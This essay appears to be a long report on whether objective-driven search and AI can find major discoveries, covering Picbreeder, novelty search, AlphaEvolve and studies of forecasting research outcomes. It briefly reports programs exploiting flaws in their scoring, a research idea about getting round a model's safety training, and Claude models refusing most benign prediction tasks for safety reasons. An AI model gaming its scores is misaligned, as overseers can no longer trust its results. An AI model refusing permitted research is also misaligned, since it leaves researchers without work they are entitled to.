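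The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley and his former student Joel Lehman think most ambitious goals are deceptive. If they are right, a machine that is better at pursuing goals may be no better at making great discoveries. Their argument began with Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures.

### The car that came from an alien face

Stanley's group at the University of Central Florida launched the website Picbreeder in 2007. It showed each visitor 15 computer-generated images. The visitor picked the ones they liked, and the software made a new set by changing these slightly at random or combining them. Visitors could repeat this for as long as they wanted, then publish an image for others to continue breeding. According to Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment*, over 1,000 people produced almost 10,000 images in seven years.

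A small neural network drew each image by calculating the brightness of each point from its position and its distance from the centre. Random changes altered the network's connections or added new ones, so the pictures could become more intricate. Almost all such networks draw meaningless blobs, yet visitors found butterflies, planets, dolphins and a skull.

Stanley was breeding variations on an alien face that another Picbreeder user had published when the eyes moved lower and began to look like wheels. He soon had a recognisable car. He had not been trying to make one, and if he had, he would never have started from a face. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of researchers' anecdotes, traces his later work on search to this surprise.

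The site had recorded every choice, so Stanley could check whether the car was a fluke. He says in an interview with Jim O'Shaughnessy, *What if our objective-driven culture is stifling our creativity?*, that almost every striking image had ancestors that did not resemble it. The skull's ancestors included images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

### Trying to breed the same pictures on purpose

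Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to breed six of these images again by setting each one as a target. They used the same software but replaced the visitors with a program that compared each image with the target, point by point, and bred from those that matched best. They did 20 runs for each target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations of 150 images.

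| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The history of the eye image shows why the matching program had trouble reaching it. For about seven generations, the images that led to it on Picbreeder looked nothing like an eye. One visitor kept them because they were appealing, but the matching program would have discarded them. In its only successful run, the program started from images that already looked a little like the target and improved them patch by patch. Even when it reached the two easiest targets, its networks had two to four times as much structure as the originals.

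Woolley and Stanley argue that a better way of comparing images would not have helped the program, because it would have rejected the eye's ancestors even more firmly. They also tested the program on an easier task, in which they gave it the right network for the simple pattern and left it to find only the strengths of five connections. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs.

A more serious problem is that the experiment's targets were images that visitors had already found. Visitors bred this skull once, and nobody knows how likely they would be to do it again if the site started afresh. The comparison also leaves out most of the visitors' work. The skull's line of descent took 74 generations of 15 images, or 1,110 images. But if each of the 10,000 published images took 20 generations, visitors looked at about three million images, not far below the 4.5 million in one of the program's full-length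 runs. So although aiming at the skull failed, the experiment does not show that someone who wants a skull is more likely to get one by ignoring skulls.

Woolley and Stanley partly accept this. They suggest that Picbreeder's real achievement was to keep producing interesting images, whatever they happened to be, and this is a claim about the rate of discovery.

### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley turned the lesson of Picbreeder into a method called novelty search, which rewards behaviour for being new and ignores how close it is to a goal. They tested it on simulated robots in mazes, with a small neural network steering each robot. The method has five steps:

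1. Run each robot and record its behaviour, which in the mazes was the place where it stopped.
2. Compare this behaviour with those of the other current robots and with an archive of earlier behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared.
3. Find the k most similar behaviours and average their distances d from the new one. The average is the robot's novelty score:

   novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

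4. Add the behaviour to the archive if its score is above a set threshold.
5. Make the next generation by slightly changing the networks of the highest-scoring robots, and repeat.

Suppose k is 3. A robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from the three nearest recorded places scores 2, while one that stops 20, 30 and 40 units away scores 30. The second is far more likely to have descendants, even if it is further from the exit. The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit only so that the search can end when one does.

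*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compared this with a goal-driven search, which favoured robots that stopped closest to the exit, measured in a straight line, and with one that picked parents at random. Both mazes had dead ends close to the exit. In the harder one, robots had to move well away from the exit before they could reach it. Each method had 40 runs per maze, and each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

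| Search method | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty-driven | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Goal-driven | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Even in the easier maze, the goal-driven search needed about three times as many robots as novelty search, an average of 56,334 against 18,274. In the harder maze it did no better than choosing at random, because it kept breeding robots that got stuck in the dead ends. Novelty search got past the dead ends because, once robots had crashed in all the easy places, they could only stop somewhere new by steering around corners. Lehman and Stanley found a similar advantage with simulated two-legged robots, which walked significantly further when the search rewarded new ways of moving than when it rewarded distance.

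Novelty search succeeded partly because the researchers chose a description of behaviour that suited the task. When they recorded only a robot's distance from the exit, so that robots in different places could count as the same, novelty search solved the harder maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The goal-driven search would also have done much better if its score had measured distance along the corridors. But calculating that distance requires already knowing the way through the maze, and in research nobody knows the way to a discovery in advance.

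### Stepping stones to ambitious goals

Stanley and Lehman extended the argument to human achievement in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, excerpted in FoAM's reading notes of the same title. They treat invention as a search through everything people could make. Inventors can reach new things only from things they already have, which serve as stepping stones. The stepping stones to a distant goal seldom resemble it, so people who judge each step by its resemblance to the goal will reject the ones they need.

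Their main example is the vacuum tube, a glass device that controls an electric current. Early electronic computers used thousands of them, but the people who developed the tubes were not thinking about computing. In O'Shaughnessy's interview, Stanley imagines telling the best scientists of about 1850 to forget vacuum tubes and build a computer, and he thinks they would have produced neither. The book suggests that "almost no prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind".

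Vacuum tubes were less essential to computers than this example implies. In 1941 the German engineer Konrad Zuse completed a programmable computer that instead used telephone relays, a kind of electrical switch. His computer fits the broader hypothesis just as well, since engineers had developed relays for telegraphs and telephones.

The argument supports the importance claim, because it implies that nobody can tell which of today's findings will turn out to be stepping stones. Choices can still be informed because, as Stanley points out, people draw on everything they have learned when they find something interesting, and they know far more about the past than about a distant goal. He does not want to abolish objectives, but he criticizes funders for demanding to know the results in advance, and he wants them to spend some of their money on work whose outcome nobody can predict.

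### Open mazes and the Moon landing

Mazes and small pictures are much simpler than science. A robot in a closed maze can stop in only so many places, so a search for new ones must eventually include the exit. To test what happens without this limit, Lehman and Stanley removed two of the harder maze's outer walls. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because robots could keep finding new places to stop by wandering into the empty space outside. The goal-driven search succeeded in 2 of 100, which is not significantly different.

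Science is more like the open maze, because a chemist could make new and useless compounds forever. Picbreeder's visitors coped with an enormous number of possible images because they wanted more than novelty. Every screen of random dots is new, but nobody would keep breeding them. Visitors kept images that were symmetrical or looked like something, so the site's success depended on human judgement as well as variety. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which AI models that can interpret images replace the visitors. The researchers told the models to aim for images of familiar objects, which gave them a broad goal but no particular picture to match.

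Planned successes are another difficulty for the argument. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and Apollo astronauts landed there in July 1969. Stanley and Lehman's general answer to such cases is that following an objective makes sense when it is "only a stepping stone away". When Kennedy made his request, rockets had already put people into space, and engineers could list much of what they still needed, such as a bigger rocket and a landing craft.

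This answer is reasonable, but it risks being circular if people judge how close a goal was only after they know whether it was reached. When Kennedy spoke, only one American had been to space, for 15 minutes, and not everyone thought a Moon landing was close. People can also think a goal is closer than it is. Some supporters of the American "war on cancer", which began in 1971, hoped for a cure by 1976.

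The earlier history of rockets also fits the book's hypothesis badly. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out the basic theory of rocket flight by 1903 because he wanted people to travel in space, and Robert Goddard, who launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, had the same ambition. But later, armies paid for most of the development because they wanted missiles. People therefore took some of the steps to the Moon in pursuit of a distant goal and others for unrelated reasons.

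If Stanley and Lehman are right about nearby goals, AI that is good only at pursuing objectives could still speed up a lot of research. Each goal it reached might also bring others within one step. But on their account, it could not find the way to a distant goal by working towards that goal directly.

### A method for finding what nobody planned

The maze results also count against the rate claim, because novelty search is a method that makes discovery more likely. Including the robots tested in failed runs, novelty search needed about 42,000 robots for each solution to the harder maze, while random selection needed more than two million. Novelty search was over 50 times as efficient, even though neither method used any information about where the exit was.

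Stanley accepts this conclusion. He told O'Shaughnessy that people can "mechanize serendipity", and that those who make lucky discoveries tend to have good track records, which would be strange if only luck were involved. According to Lux Capital's *The future of science in an age of spending cuts*, he has worked as senior vice president of open-endedness at Lila Sciences, a company that builds AI for scientific research. The Glasgow chemistry robot that explored oil droplets without a target result applied a similar approach to physical experiments.

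Novelty search does not guarantee any particular discovery, so a company that needs a drug for one disease cannot simply reward its chemists for novelty. This matters much less for society as a whole, which benefits from many kinds of discovery.

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, an essay for the interview channel Machine Learning Street Talk, Budd and Scarfe (2026) build on Stanley's work but doubt that AI can do this alone. They argue that creative people can tell which new combinations make sense because they understand how the ideas in their field developed. Without such knowledge, they say, a superintelligence would be like monkeys at typewriters, only faster. They think language models mostly recombine what they have read, so people have to supply the missing judgement.

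Part of their evidence comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), a paper by Stanley, Lehman and two colleagues. It compares the network that Picbreeder visitors bred to draw a skull with one that learned to draw the same skull by standard training. Visitors had chosen symmetrical images early on, and the bred network kept that symmetry as it grew. Changing a single connection in the bred network opens and closes the skull's mouth. The trained network draws an almost identical picture, but its features are entangled, so changing one tends to spoil others. Budd and Scarfe admit that the comparison is not quite fair, because training a network to draw only one picture does not reward it for learning how skulls work in general.

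Part of Budd and Scarfe's essay is out of date. They wrote in January 2026 that mathematicians had learned nothing profound from reasoning models, and by November AI had proved several famous conjectures. But mathematicians had stated those conjectures long before, so the proofs don't show whether AI can recognise a promising direction that nobody has pointed out. Budd and Scarfe also made an exception for systems that combine a language model with an outside check on its ideas, and they thought these systems had already produced original mathematics.

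### AlphaEvolve: keeping a score and preserving variety

AlphaEvolve, the best known of these systems, searches for better computer programs. Google DeepMind announced it in 2025. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the cycle that AlphaEvolve shares with OpenEvolve, an open-source version. The system picks a program from a database and prompts a language model to improve it. It then runs the new program, scores the result, and stores the program for later rounds. The cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

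The score makes this a goal-driven search, so it could get stuck like the robots in the dead ends. *RankEvolve* (2026), which applies the same approach to search engines, warns that progress would soon stall if the system always worked on improving its highest-scoring program. These systems therefore keep a variety of programs, including some with low scores.

One way to do so is MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into the cells of a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. RankEvolve's grid sorts programs by their length and by how much their text differs from that of the other programs. Suppose the best long program scores 90 and the best short one scores 60. A search that kept only the top scorers would discard the short program, but MAP-Elites keeps it because it is the best in its cell, and a later change to it may lead to a program that scores 95. *GAE* (2026) measures the success of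 the whole grid by adding up the scores in all the filled cells. Filling an empty cell raises this total, as does replacing a program with a better one.

A second way is to divide the programs into "islands" that develop separately and occasionally exchange their best programs. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve's developers credited both ideas as inspirations but gave few details, while OpenEvolve's code shows one way to combine them.

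Tests of a similar system suggest that the variety is necessary. *CodeEvolve* (2025) switched off parts of its system in turn and found that the system needed MAP-Elites to beat AlphaEvolve's results on the test problems. Exchanges between islands also helped, but too many made the programs more alike and the results worse. This evidence is direct, but it comes from a small set of mathematical problems.

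AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) with complex entries using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Both methods also work on larger matrices when applied repeatedly. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes five rounds, so the new method needs (48/49)⁵, or about 90%, as many multiplications as Strassen's. The saving is modest, but mathematicians had looked for one for more than fifty years.

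So a search can have a goal and still keep stepping stones that do not look promising. But it still needs a score that a computer can calculate, and someone has to choose the problem. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* notes that programs can also earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Its system uses a second AI agent to look for such programs and reject them. Machine Learning Street Talk's *When AI Discovers The Next Transformer* (2026) features Robert Lange of Sakana AI, whose system, ShinkaEvolve, also evolves programs. The programme's central argument is that AlphaEvolve and similar systems improve solutions to fixed problems, whereas scientific progress also requires changing the problems.

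### AI use and the range of research topics

Scientists as a group may come to study a narrower range of topics even while a system keeps plenty of variety in its own database. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined this in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (*Nature*, 2026), using 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify papers whose authors had used AI, and experts checked a sample of its classifications. To compare topics, they gave each paper a position in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how widely the papers were spread.

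Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and engagement between scientists was 22% lower. A likely reason is that AI is most useful where data are already plentiful, so it draws scientists towards established questions.

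The researchers accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, which would exaggerate its apparent benefit. Scientists who use AI may also have worked in narrower fields to begin with. And the method misses papers whose authors used AI without mentioning it. Such papers have probably become more common since language models became everyday tools.

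Even if AI caused the whole 4.63% narrowing, three times as many papers spread over the remaining 95% of the range would still mean more work on most topics. The danger is greater if the topics that scientists abandon include stepping stones to something important, and counting papers or citations can't show whether they do. Concentration can also help, because scientists who work on the same question may reach a practical solution sooner. Hao and his colleagues suggest building AI systems that help scientists carry out new kinds of observations and experiments, as well as analyse the data they already have.

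## The laser and after: can people or AI tell which advances will matter

Scientists would not abandon an important stepping stone if they could tell it was important. The laser is a standard example of how hard it is to tell. Charles Townes, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on it, developed the idea with a colleague at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. He recalled that the company's patent lawyers at first refused to patent the idea because light waves "had never been of any importance to communications".

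The economist Nathan Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, compares the lawyers' judgement with what followed. The best transatlantic telephone cable in 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once. The first to use laser light and glass fibres, which opened in 1988, could carry 40,000, and the cables of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million. Popper's proof is about predicting future discoveries, but the lawyers misjudged the uses of a discovery that had already been made.

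### Why the uses of an invention are hard to foresee

New technologies usually start out primitive. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, filled a huge room and relied on 18,000 vacuum tubes. Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, had some reason to doubt that many people would want such a machine, but he failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences made the same kind of mistake about jet engines in 1940. It dismissed gas turbines for aircraft because it believed they would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year British engineers were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

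The value of an invention also depends on other inventions. Lasers were useless for telephone calls without glass fibres that could carry light over long distances, and the fibres of the early 1960s were too crude. The lawyers could not have foreseen what the laser would do for telephones without also foreseeing better fibres. Even in 1981, a good book on the telecommunications industry did not mention fibre optics.

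People find it harder still to imagine a whole new system, so they tend to see a new technology as a supplement to an old one. In the 1830s, people expected railways to carry goods to the canals from places where canals couldn't be built. Guglielmo Marconi saw radio as a way to send private messages where there were no wires, such as to ships, and did not imagine broadcasting.

Many inventors are also trying to solve one narrow problem. British engineers built the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people saw it only as a pump. Doctors first used beta blockers for two heart conditions and now use them for more than 20 conditions, including high blood pressure.

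Rosenberg admits that his evidence is anecdotal. He chose his examples from the most important innovations of the century, and their uses surprised people. But other important innovations had an obvious use, such as Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which succeeded in its trial in 1955. Rosenberg also cites surveys in which companies spent about 80% of their research money on improving products they already sold, and the uses of those improvements are mostly known. The claim that an invention's importance is hard to predict is therefore most convincing for inventions that, like the laser, did not replace anything.

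Even then, somebody often does foresee the main use. Bell Labs changed its mind and in 1958 applied for a patent titled "Masers and Maser Communications System", two years before anyone built a working laser. David Sarnoff, an immigrant with little schooling who later ran the radio company RCA, foresaw radio bringing music and news to every household, which Marconi did not. But other people were equally confident about visions that were never realized, and it would have been hard to tell in advance which to believe.

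If the importance of an invention depends on later ones, faster invention would reveal sooner what the earlier ones are good for. But adoption can still be slow. Electric power became available to American factories in the early 1880s, but only a quarter of them used it in 1910, and it did not noticeably raise productivity until the 1920s. Much of the delay came from having to redesign factories, and owners did not want to scrap buildings that still worked. An AI that invented better electric motors would not have removed that obstacle.

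### Luck and ability in scientists' careers

Researchers can study importance more systematically in scientific papers than in inventions, because they can count how often later papers cite each one. Citations are a crude measure of importance, but they exist for millions of papers, including those that had little or no influence.

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, followed the careers of 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They measured each paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. The researchers call this the random-impact rule, and found that it also held in biology, chemistry, economics and other fields. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn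 did his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire.

The rule is consistent with the common observation that scientists do their best work when they are fairly young. Most of the physicists published their most cited paper within 20 years of their first, and this pattern stayed the same when the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers. Physicists have more hits in those years because they publish more papers then, and each paper has the same chance of being a hit.

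This looks like good evidence for the chance claim. The researchers tested the idea by assuming that every physicist draws the impact of each paper from the same pool, so that the only difference between physicists is how many papers they write. This model reproduced the random timing, but it failed to reproduce the differences between people. Some physicists had many highly cited papers and others had few, even when they had published equally often. The researchers therefore added a personal factor:

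impact = Q × p

Here p is a project's potential, which every physicist draws at random from the same pool, and Q measures how well a particular physicist turns that potential into citations. Q is based on the average logarithm of a person's citation counts, so a single lucky paper hardly changes it.

If Q only reflected past luck, it would drift back towards the average over a career. To check this, the researchers calculated Q separately for the first and second halves of the work of 823 physicists, each with at least 50 papers. For 95% of them, the two values differed by no more than chance would explain. Q was also better than total citations or number of papers for identifying Nobel laureates.

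In the fitted model, the variance on a logarithmic scale is 0.93 for p (luck) and 0.21 for Q (ability), so luck accounts for about 82% of the variation between papers. But Q greatly affects the chance of an exceptional paper. For a physicist with a typical Q of about 2.5, each paper has roughly one chance in 5,700 of reaching 200 citations in the model. For a physicist with twice that Q, the chance is about one in 470, or twelve times higher, because the first physicist needs a project with a p of at least 79 while the second needs only 40, and projects become much rarer as p rises. Writing twice as many papers would at most double the chance of having such a success.

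So something that lasts throughout a career raises the odds of an important paper, contrary to the claim that nothing does, but it is less clear what that something is. Roberta Sinatra, in Northeastern University's *New study*, stresses that Q measures how the scientific community perceives a person's work, and that it may reflect where the person studied and worked, or even gender. If other scientists cite a paper more because its author is at a famous university, a high Q does not mean better research, and an AI could not get the same benefit by being more intelligent. Q also does not rise with experience, so physicists apparently do not learn to improve it by doing more research, and the study does not show how to raise a person's odds.

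### How well reviewers predict the results of research

Funders have to judge importance before the work is done. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks panels of experts to score each proposal, turns the scores into percentiles in which 0 is the best, and funds the top ones. Two economists compared these scores with the results of 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. They adjusted for the applicant's field, publications, earlier grants and university, so that reviewers got no credit for recognising a strong CV. Grants scored about ten percentile points worse still produced, on average, 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents.

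The reviewers were, if anything, better at spotting the biggest successes. A score worse by the same amount was associated with 16% fewer papers among the 5% most cited of their year, and 22% fewer among the top 0.1%. This relationship suggests that the reviewers could tell, to some extent, which research would matter.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. It covered only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the agency now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in results. A grant picked at random from the more cited half had a better score than one picked at random from the less cited half only about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

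Both results can be true because citations vary so much between grants. The average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A difference of 15% of the average, or about 44 citations, is very hard to detect when comparing two grants but useful to an agency that funds thousands. Fang and colleagues also made the task harder by leaving out the weaker proposals, and they accept that reviewers can tell sound proposals from seriously flawed ones. They suggest that reviewers pick the best fifth and the agency then choose among these by lottery.

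Reviewers' dislike of unusual ideas may be part of the problem. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 150 research proposals to 142 medical researchers for evaluation. A one-standard-deviation increase in a proposal's novelty lowered its expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. Penalizing novelty would be a serious mistake if novel research were more likely to matter, but reasonable caution if novel projects usually failed.

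### Surprising combinations

Shi and Evans (2019), in *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, investigated novelty using some 20 million biomedical papers, half a million physics papers and 6.5 million American patents. They treated each paper as a combination of subjects, which they took from its keywords, and of fields, which they took from the journals it cited. A statistical model learned from earlier years which elements tend to go together. The novelty of a combination is

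novelty = −log P

where P is the model's probability that its elements belong together. A combination with a P of 1/10 scores 2.3, for example, and one with a P of 1/1,000 scores 6.9.

Most research was easy to anticipate. When the model compared a combination of subjects from a paper published the following year with a random combination, it rated the real one as more likely at least 95% of the time. This test was fairly easy, because most random combinations make no sense. But the papers that the model rated least likely were the most successful. Biomedical papers with the most surprising combinations of both subjects and fields had nearly a 50% chance of being among the 10% most cited papers of their year, about five times the usual rate. These papers typically came from researchers who had left their own field to solve a problem in a distant one.

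This suggests that people can have some idea of where important work will come from even if they cannot say what the discovery will be. But the data include only published work, so they don't show that a funder should back surprising projects. Suppose that scientists start 100 surprising projects and 100 ordinary ones. They publish ten of the surprising projects, of which five become hits, and 80 of the ordinary ones, of which eight become hits. A surprising paper is then five times as likely to be a hit as an ordinary one, even though the 100 ordinary projects produced more hits.

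The evidence from patents is mixed as well. Shi and Evans found that the most novel patents were about twice as likely as others to be highly cited. By contrast, Kwon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Suspense and Surprise in the Book of Technology*, found that surprising patents did worse than average, though a few led to breakthroughs. They divided technology into 438 broad classes and studied the first patent to link each pair. Patents that made links their model had long predicted received more citations and had a higher market value. About a quarter of all the new links were surprising, compared with half of Thomas Edison's and two-thirds of Nikola Tesla's, but those two inventors were picked because they had succeeded.

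Kwon and colleagues found that at any time there were about 20,000 pairs of technologies that their model predicted someone would combine but nobody yet had. These are candidates for the overdue inventions that seem easiest for AI to bring forward. The model can list the pairs, but it doesn't show which ones would work or what they would be used for.

### CUSP: testing AI on scientific advances

Whether AI can foresee important advances better than people is a separate question, and the largest test so far gave discouraging results. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a set of questions called CUSP from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. Most of the events were papers in leading journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, or prominent papers in AI. The researchers tested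 six models, mainly on events after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. There were four kinds of question:

- whether an advance would happen by a given date
- which of four methods would make it possible
- how the model would solve the problem itself
- when the advance would become public

The models did best at choosing the method. GPT-5.4, the most recent model, chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had to propose a solution without seeing any options, it scored only 5 out of 10. No model did much better than a coin flip at predicting whether the advance would happen, with results from 45% to 53%. All the models predicted dates that were too late on average, by five months to three years. GPT-5.4's average error was nine and a half months.

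The yes-or-no result is weaker evidence of poor foresight than it looks. If the models' only problem were a lack of foresight, they should have done well on events from before their cutoffs, which their training data could have covered. But GPT-5.4 scored about 50% on those too, and for the other models tested on events from both before and after their cutoffs, the two scores differed by no more than five percentage points. The test is therefore probably measuring something besides foresight.

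One of the sample questions, about drugs that act on the same receptor as morphine and favour one step of the receptor's chemical cycle over another, suggests what this might be. The model had to predict whether someone would show by December 2025 that these drugs strengthen pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. In a second version, it had to predict whether someone would show the same preference for one step without any strengthening of pain relief. The correct answers were yes to the first and no to the second, and GPT-5.4 got both wrong. Answering correctly required knowing how one experiment in mice had turned out. A forecaster who rightly expected progress towards safer painkillers could easily have got both wrong too.

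Wu and colleagues also point out that a forecaster who always answered no would have been right 57% of the time, more often than any of the models. This comparison seems unfair because the 57% is the share of all yes-or-no questions whose answer was no (3,656 of 6,411), while the models' scores give equal weight to the true claims and the altered ones. Scored the same way as the models, always answering no would earn 50%.

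The date questions have a different weakness. Every event had already happened by March 2026, so a model could guess many years too late but only slightly too early. Someone who did not know when the collection ended would tend to guess too late, even with good judgement. One question avoided this problem because nobody knew the answer when the researchers asked it. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI uses a computer, was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. It reached 83% in May, earlier than any of them had predicted. This is only one question, but it suggests that the models underestimated progress in AI.

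In a smaller comparison, people and GPT-4o were given the same background material on 100 advances in AI. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 52.5%. So at least some of the questions are answerable, and fine detail cannot fully explain the models' failure. However, the participants answered after many of the events had happened. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but some may have half-remembered the results. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, and nobody has published a comparison between people and the latest models on these questions.

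A forecaster can do well on such tests by being vague, which is the opposite of the problem with CUSP's detailed questions. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models recent papers on a machine learning topic and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue over the next few months. When given a summary of the papers, the small model Qwen2.5-7B produced at least one idea that matched a later paper in 95% of cases, compared with 76% for the much larger GPT-4.1. But the small model's ideas were also broader, and broad ideas match more papers. Li, Tang and colleagues could not tell how much of its lead came from this breadth.

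### Predicting the results of experiments

Scientists can often choose a good experiment by predicting which of several options will work best, and AI has sometimes beaten experts at such predictions. This choice may not require knowing which advances will matter in 20 years.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which forecasters saw two ideas for AI research, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, and predicted which would perform better. On ideas about language processing, a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on past results and access to earlier papers chose correctly 64% of the time, far more often than 25 human experts. On the full set of questions, which covered more of AI research, it was right 77% of the time. Models without the extra training did no better than guessing, even when they could look up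 the same papers. The trained model's skill evidently came from studying how earlier ideas had turned out, so at least some of the success of research ideas follows patterns that a system can learn.

Experiments in the natural sciences have been harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models and human experts on 405 questions about experimental results, which specialists wrote from recent studies in physics, chemistry and biology. The models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and the experts about 20%. The best models were slightly more accurate, but the experts could tell which results they were likely to get right, which is more useful. They were right about 5% of the time on results they rated as unpredictable without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on results they rated as highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the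 time, however predictable they rated the result.

This matters because a laboratory can save money only if it knows which predictions to trust. Suppose it is considering 100 experiments and an expert is 80% sure of the results of 20 of them. The laboratory can skip those 20 and spend its time on the others. A model that is right as often as the expert overall, but whose confidence doesn't indicate which predictions are more likely to be right, would not help the laboratory decide which experiments to skip.

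The models in that test, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now a year or so old. In November 2026, *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each task described a set of real experiments that differed in a few details, and the model had to rank them by their results. In one task, it ranked 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product they would yield. The models had up to eight hours per task and could search the web, write programs and run simulations, but they were not allowed to look up the answers. The test also included 16 tasks from unpublished experiments. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0.

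On the public tasks, the best system averaged 0.478. The calculation used earlier for drug candidates gives an estimate of the benefit. A typical task had 16 experiments, and the highest of 16 random draws from the bell curve is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The model's top-ranked experiment should therefore give a result about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean (0.478 × 1.77). A scientist without the model could expect the same from running three of the experiments at random and keeping the best result. So the model would save roughly two experiments out of three if the scientist wanted only one good result.

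That is a useful gain, and it probably doesn't come only from memory, since 12 of the 13 systems also did significantly better than chance on the unpublished experiments. The models' scores on the public tasks may even be lower than they would be in ordinary work, because the researchers left out experiments with an obvious trend and chose many tasks partly for their difficulty. But Claude Opus 5.5 and another Claude model refused most of the tasks for safety reasons, so their scores are based on fewer experiments.

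Two other results suggest that scaling may not easily improve these predictions. GPT-6 Astra typically took almost five times as long at its highest setting as at its medium setting and did no better. It and the other models often ran elaborate simulations of quantities that did not determine the result. The systems' rankings also agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the experiments (0.33), so they tended to make the same mistakes, and a laboratory that asked ten models for advice would get much less than ten independent opinions.

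Predictions should improve more easily where a model can try an experiment, see the result and choose again. In AI research, this takes only hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' results there with less than half the computing time for experiments.

### Predicting which papers people will cite

Several groups have trained AI to predict papers' importance, measured by citations. *ReviewGuard* (2026) describes a small language model trained first on 20,000 peer reviews and then on the citations that papers later received. It was tested on AI papers that a conference had rejected but that were later published elsewhere. The model's scores correlated at 0.776 with later citations, compared with 0.492 for human reviewers' scores. It also identified 10.2% of the rejected papers that became highly cited, more than five times as many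 as the reviewers did.

A correlation of 0.776 is remarkably high compared with the NIH panels' results, but the model read finished papers, whereas the panels read proposals for work not yet done. The results concentrate on the 1,000 most cited papers, all in one fast-moving field, and the scores aren't adjusted for differences in citation rates between subfields. A model could do well partly by learning which topics were becoming fashionable. That is a kind of foresight, but it differs from recognising that a paper on an unfashionable topic is important.

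*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) partly addresses this problem by comparing papers only within the same field and year. The researchers trained one model to pick which paper in each pair had received far more citations, then used its output to train a second model to propose research ideas. If this works, AI would be choosing research directions as well as carrying out experiments. But the second model is rewarded for ideas that resemble past successes, and Shi and Evans found that the papers with the most impact were those to which a model of past research gave the lowest probability.

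Training on citations also favours work whose importance shows up quickly. In 1917 Albert Einstein published the theory of how light can make atoms emit more light of the same kind, the process that lasers use. More than 40 years passed before anyone built a laser, and about 70 before lasers carried telephone calls across the Atlantic. A model trained on the first ten years of citations would have had no information about either development.

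## The transformer and automated AI research

Nearly all of today's leading language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that eight researchers at Google introduced in June 2017 in the paper *Attention Is All You Need*. They designed it to translate sentences. AI companies now hope that AI will do much of the research that improves AI. If the field's largest advances come from rare ideas like the transformer, which people neither plan nor fully appreciate at first, an automated researcher might make many small improvements but rarely a large one.

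### From translation to general language models

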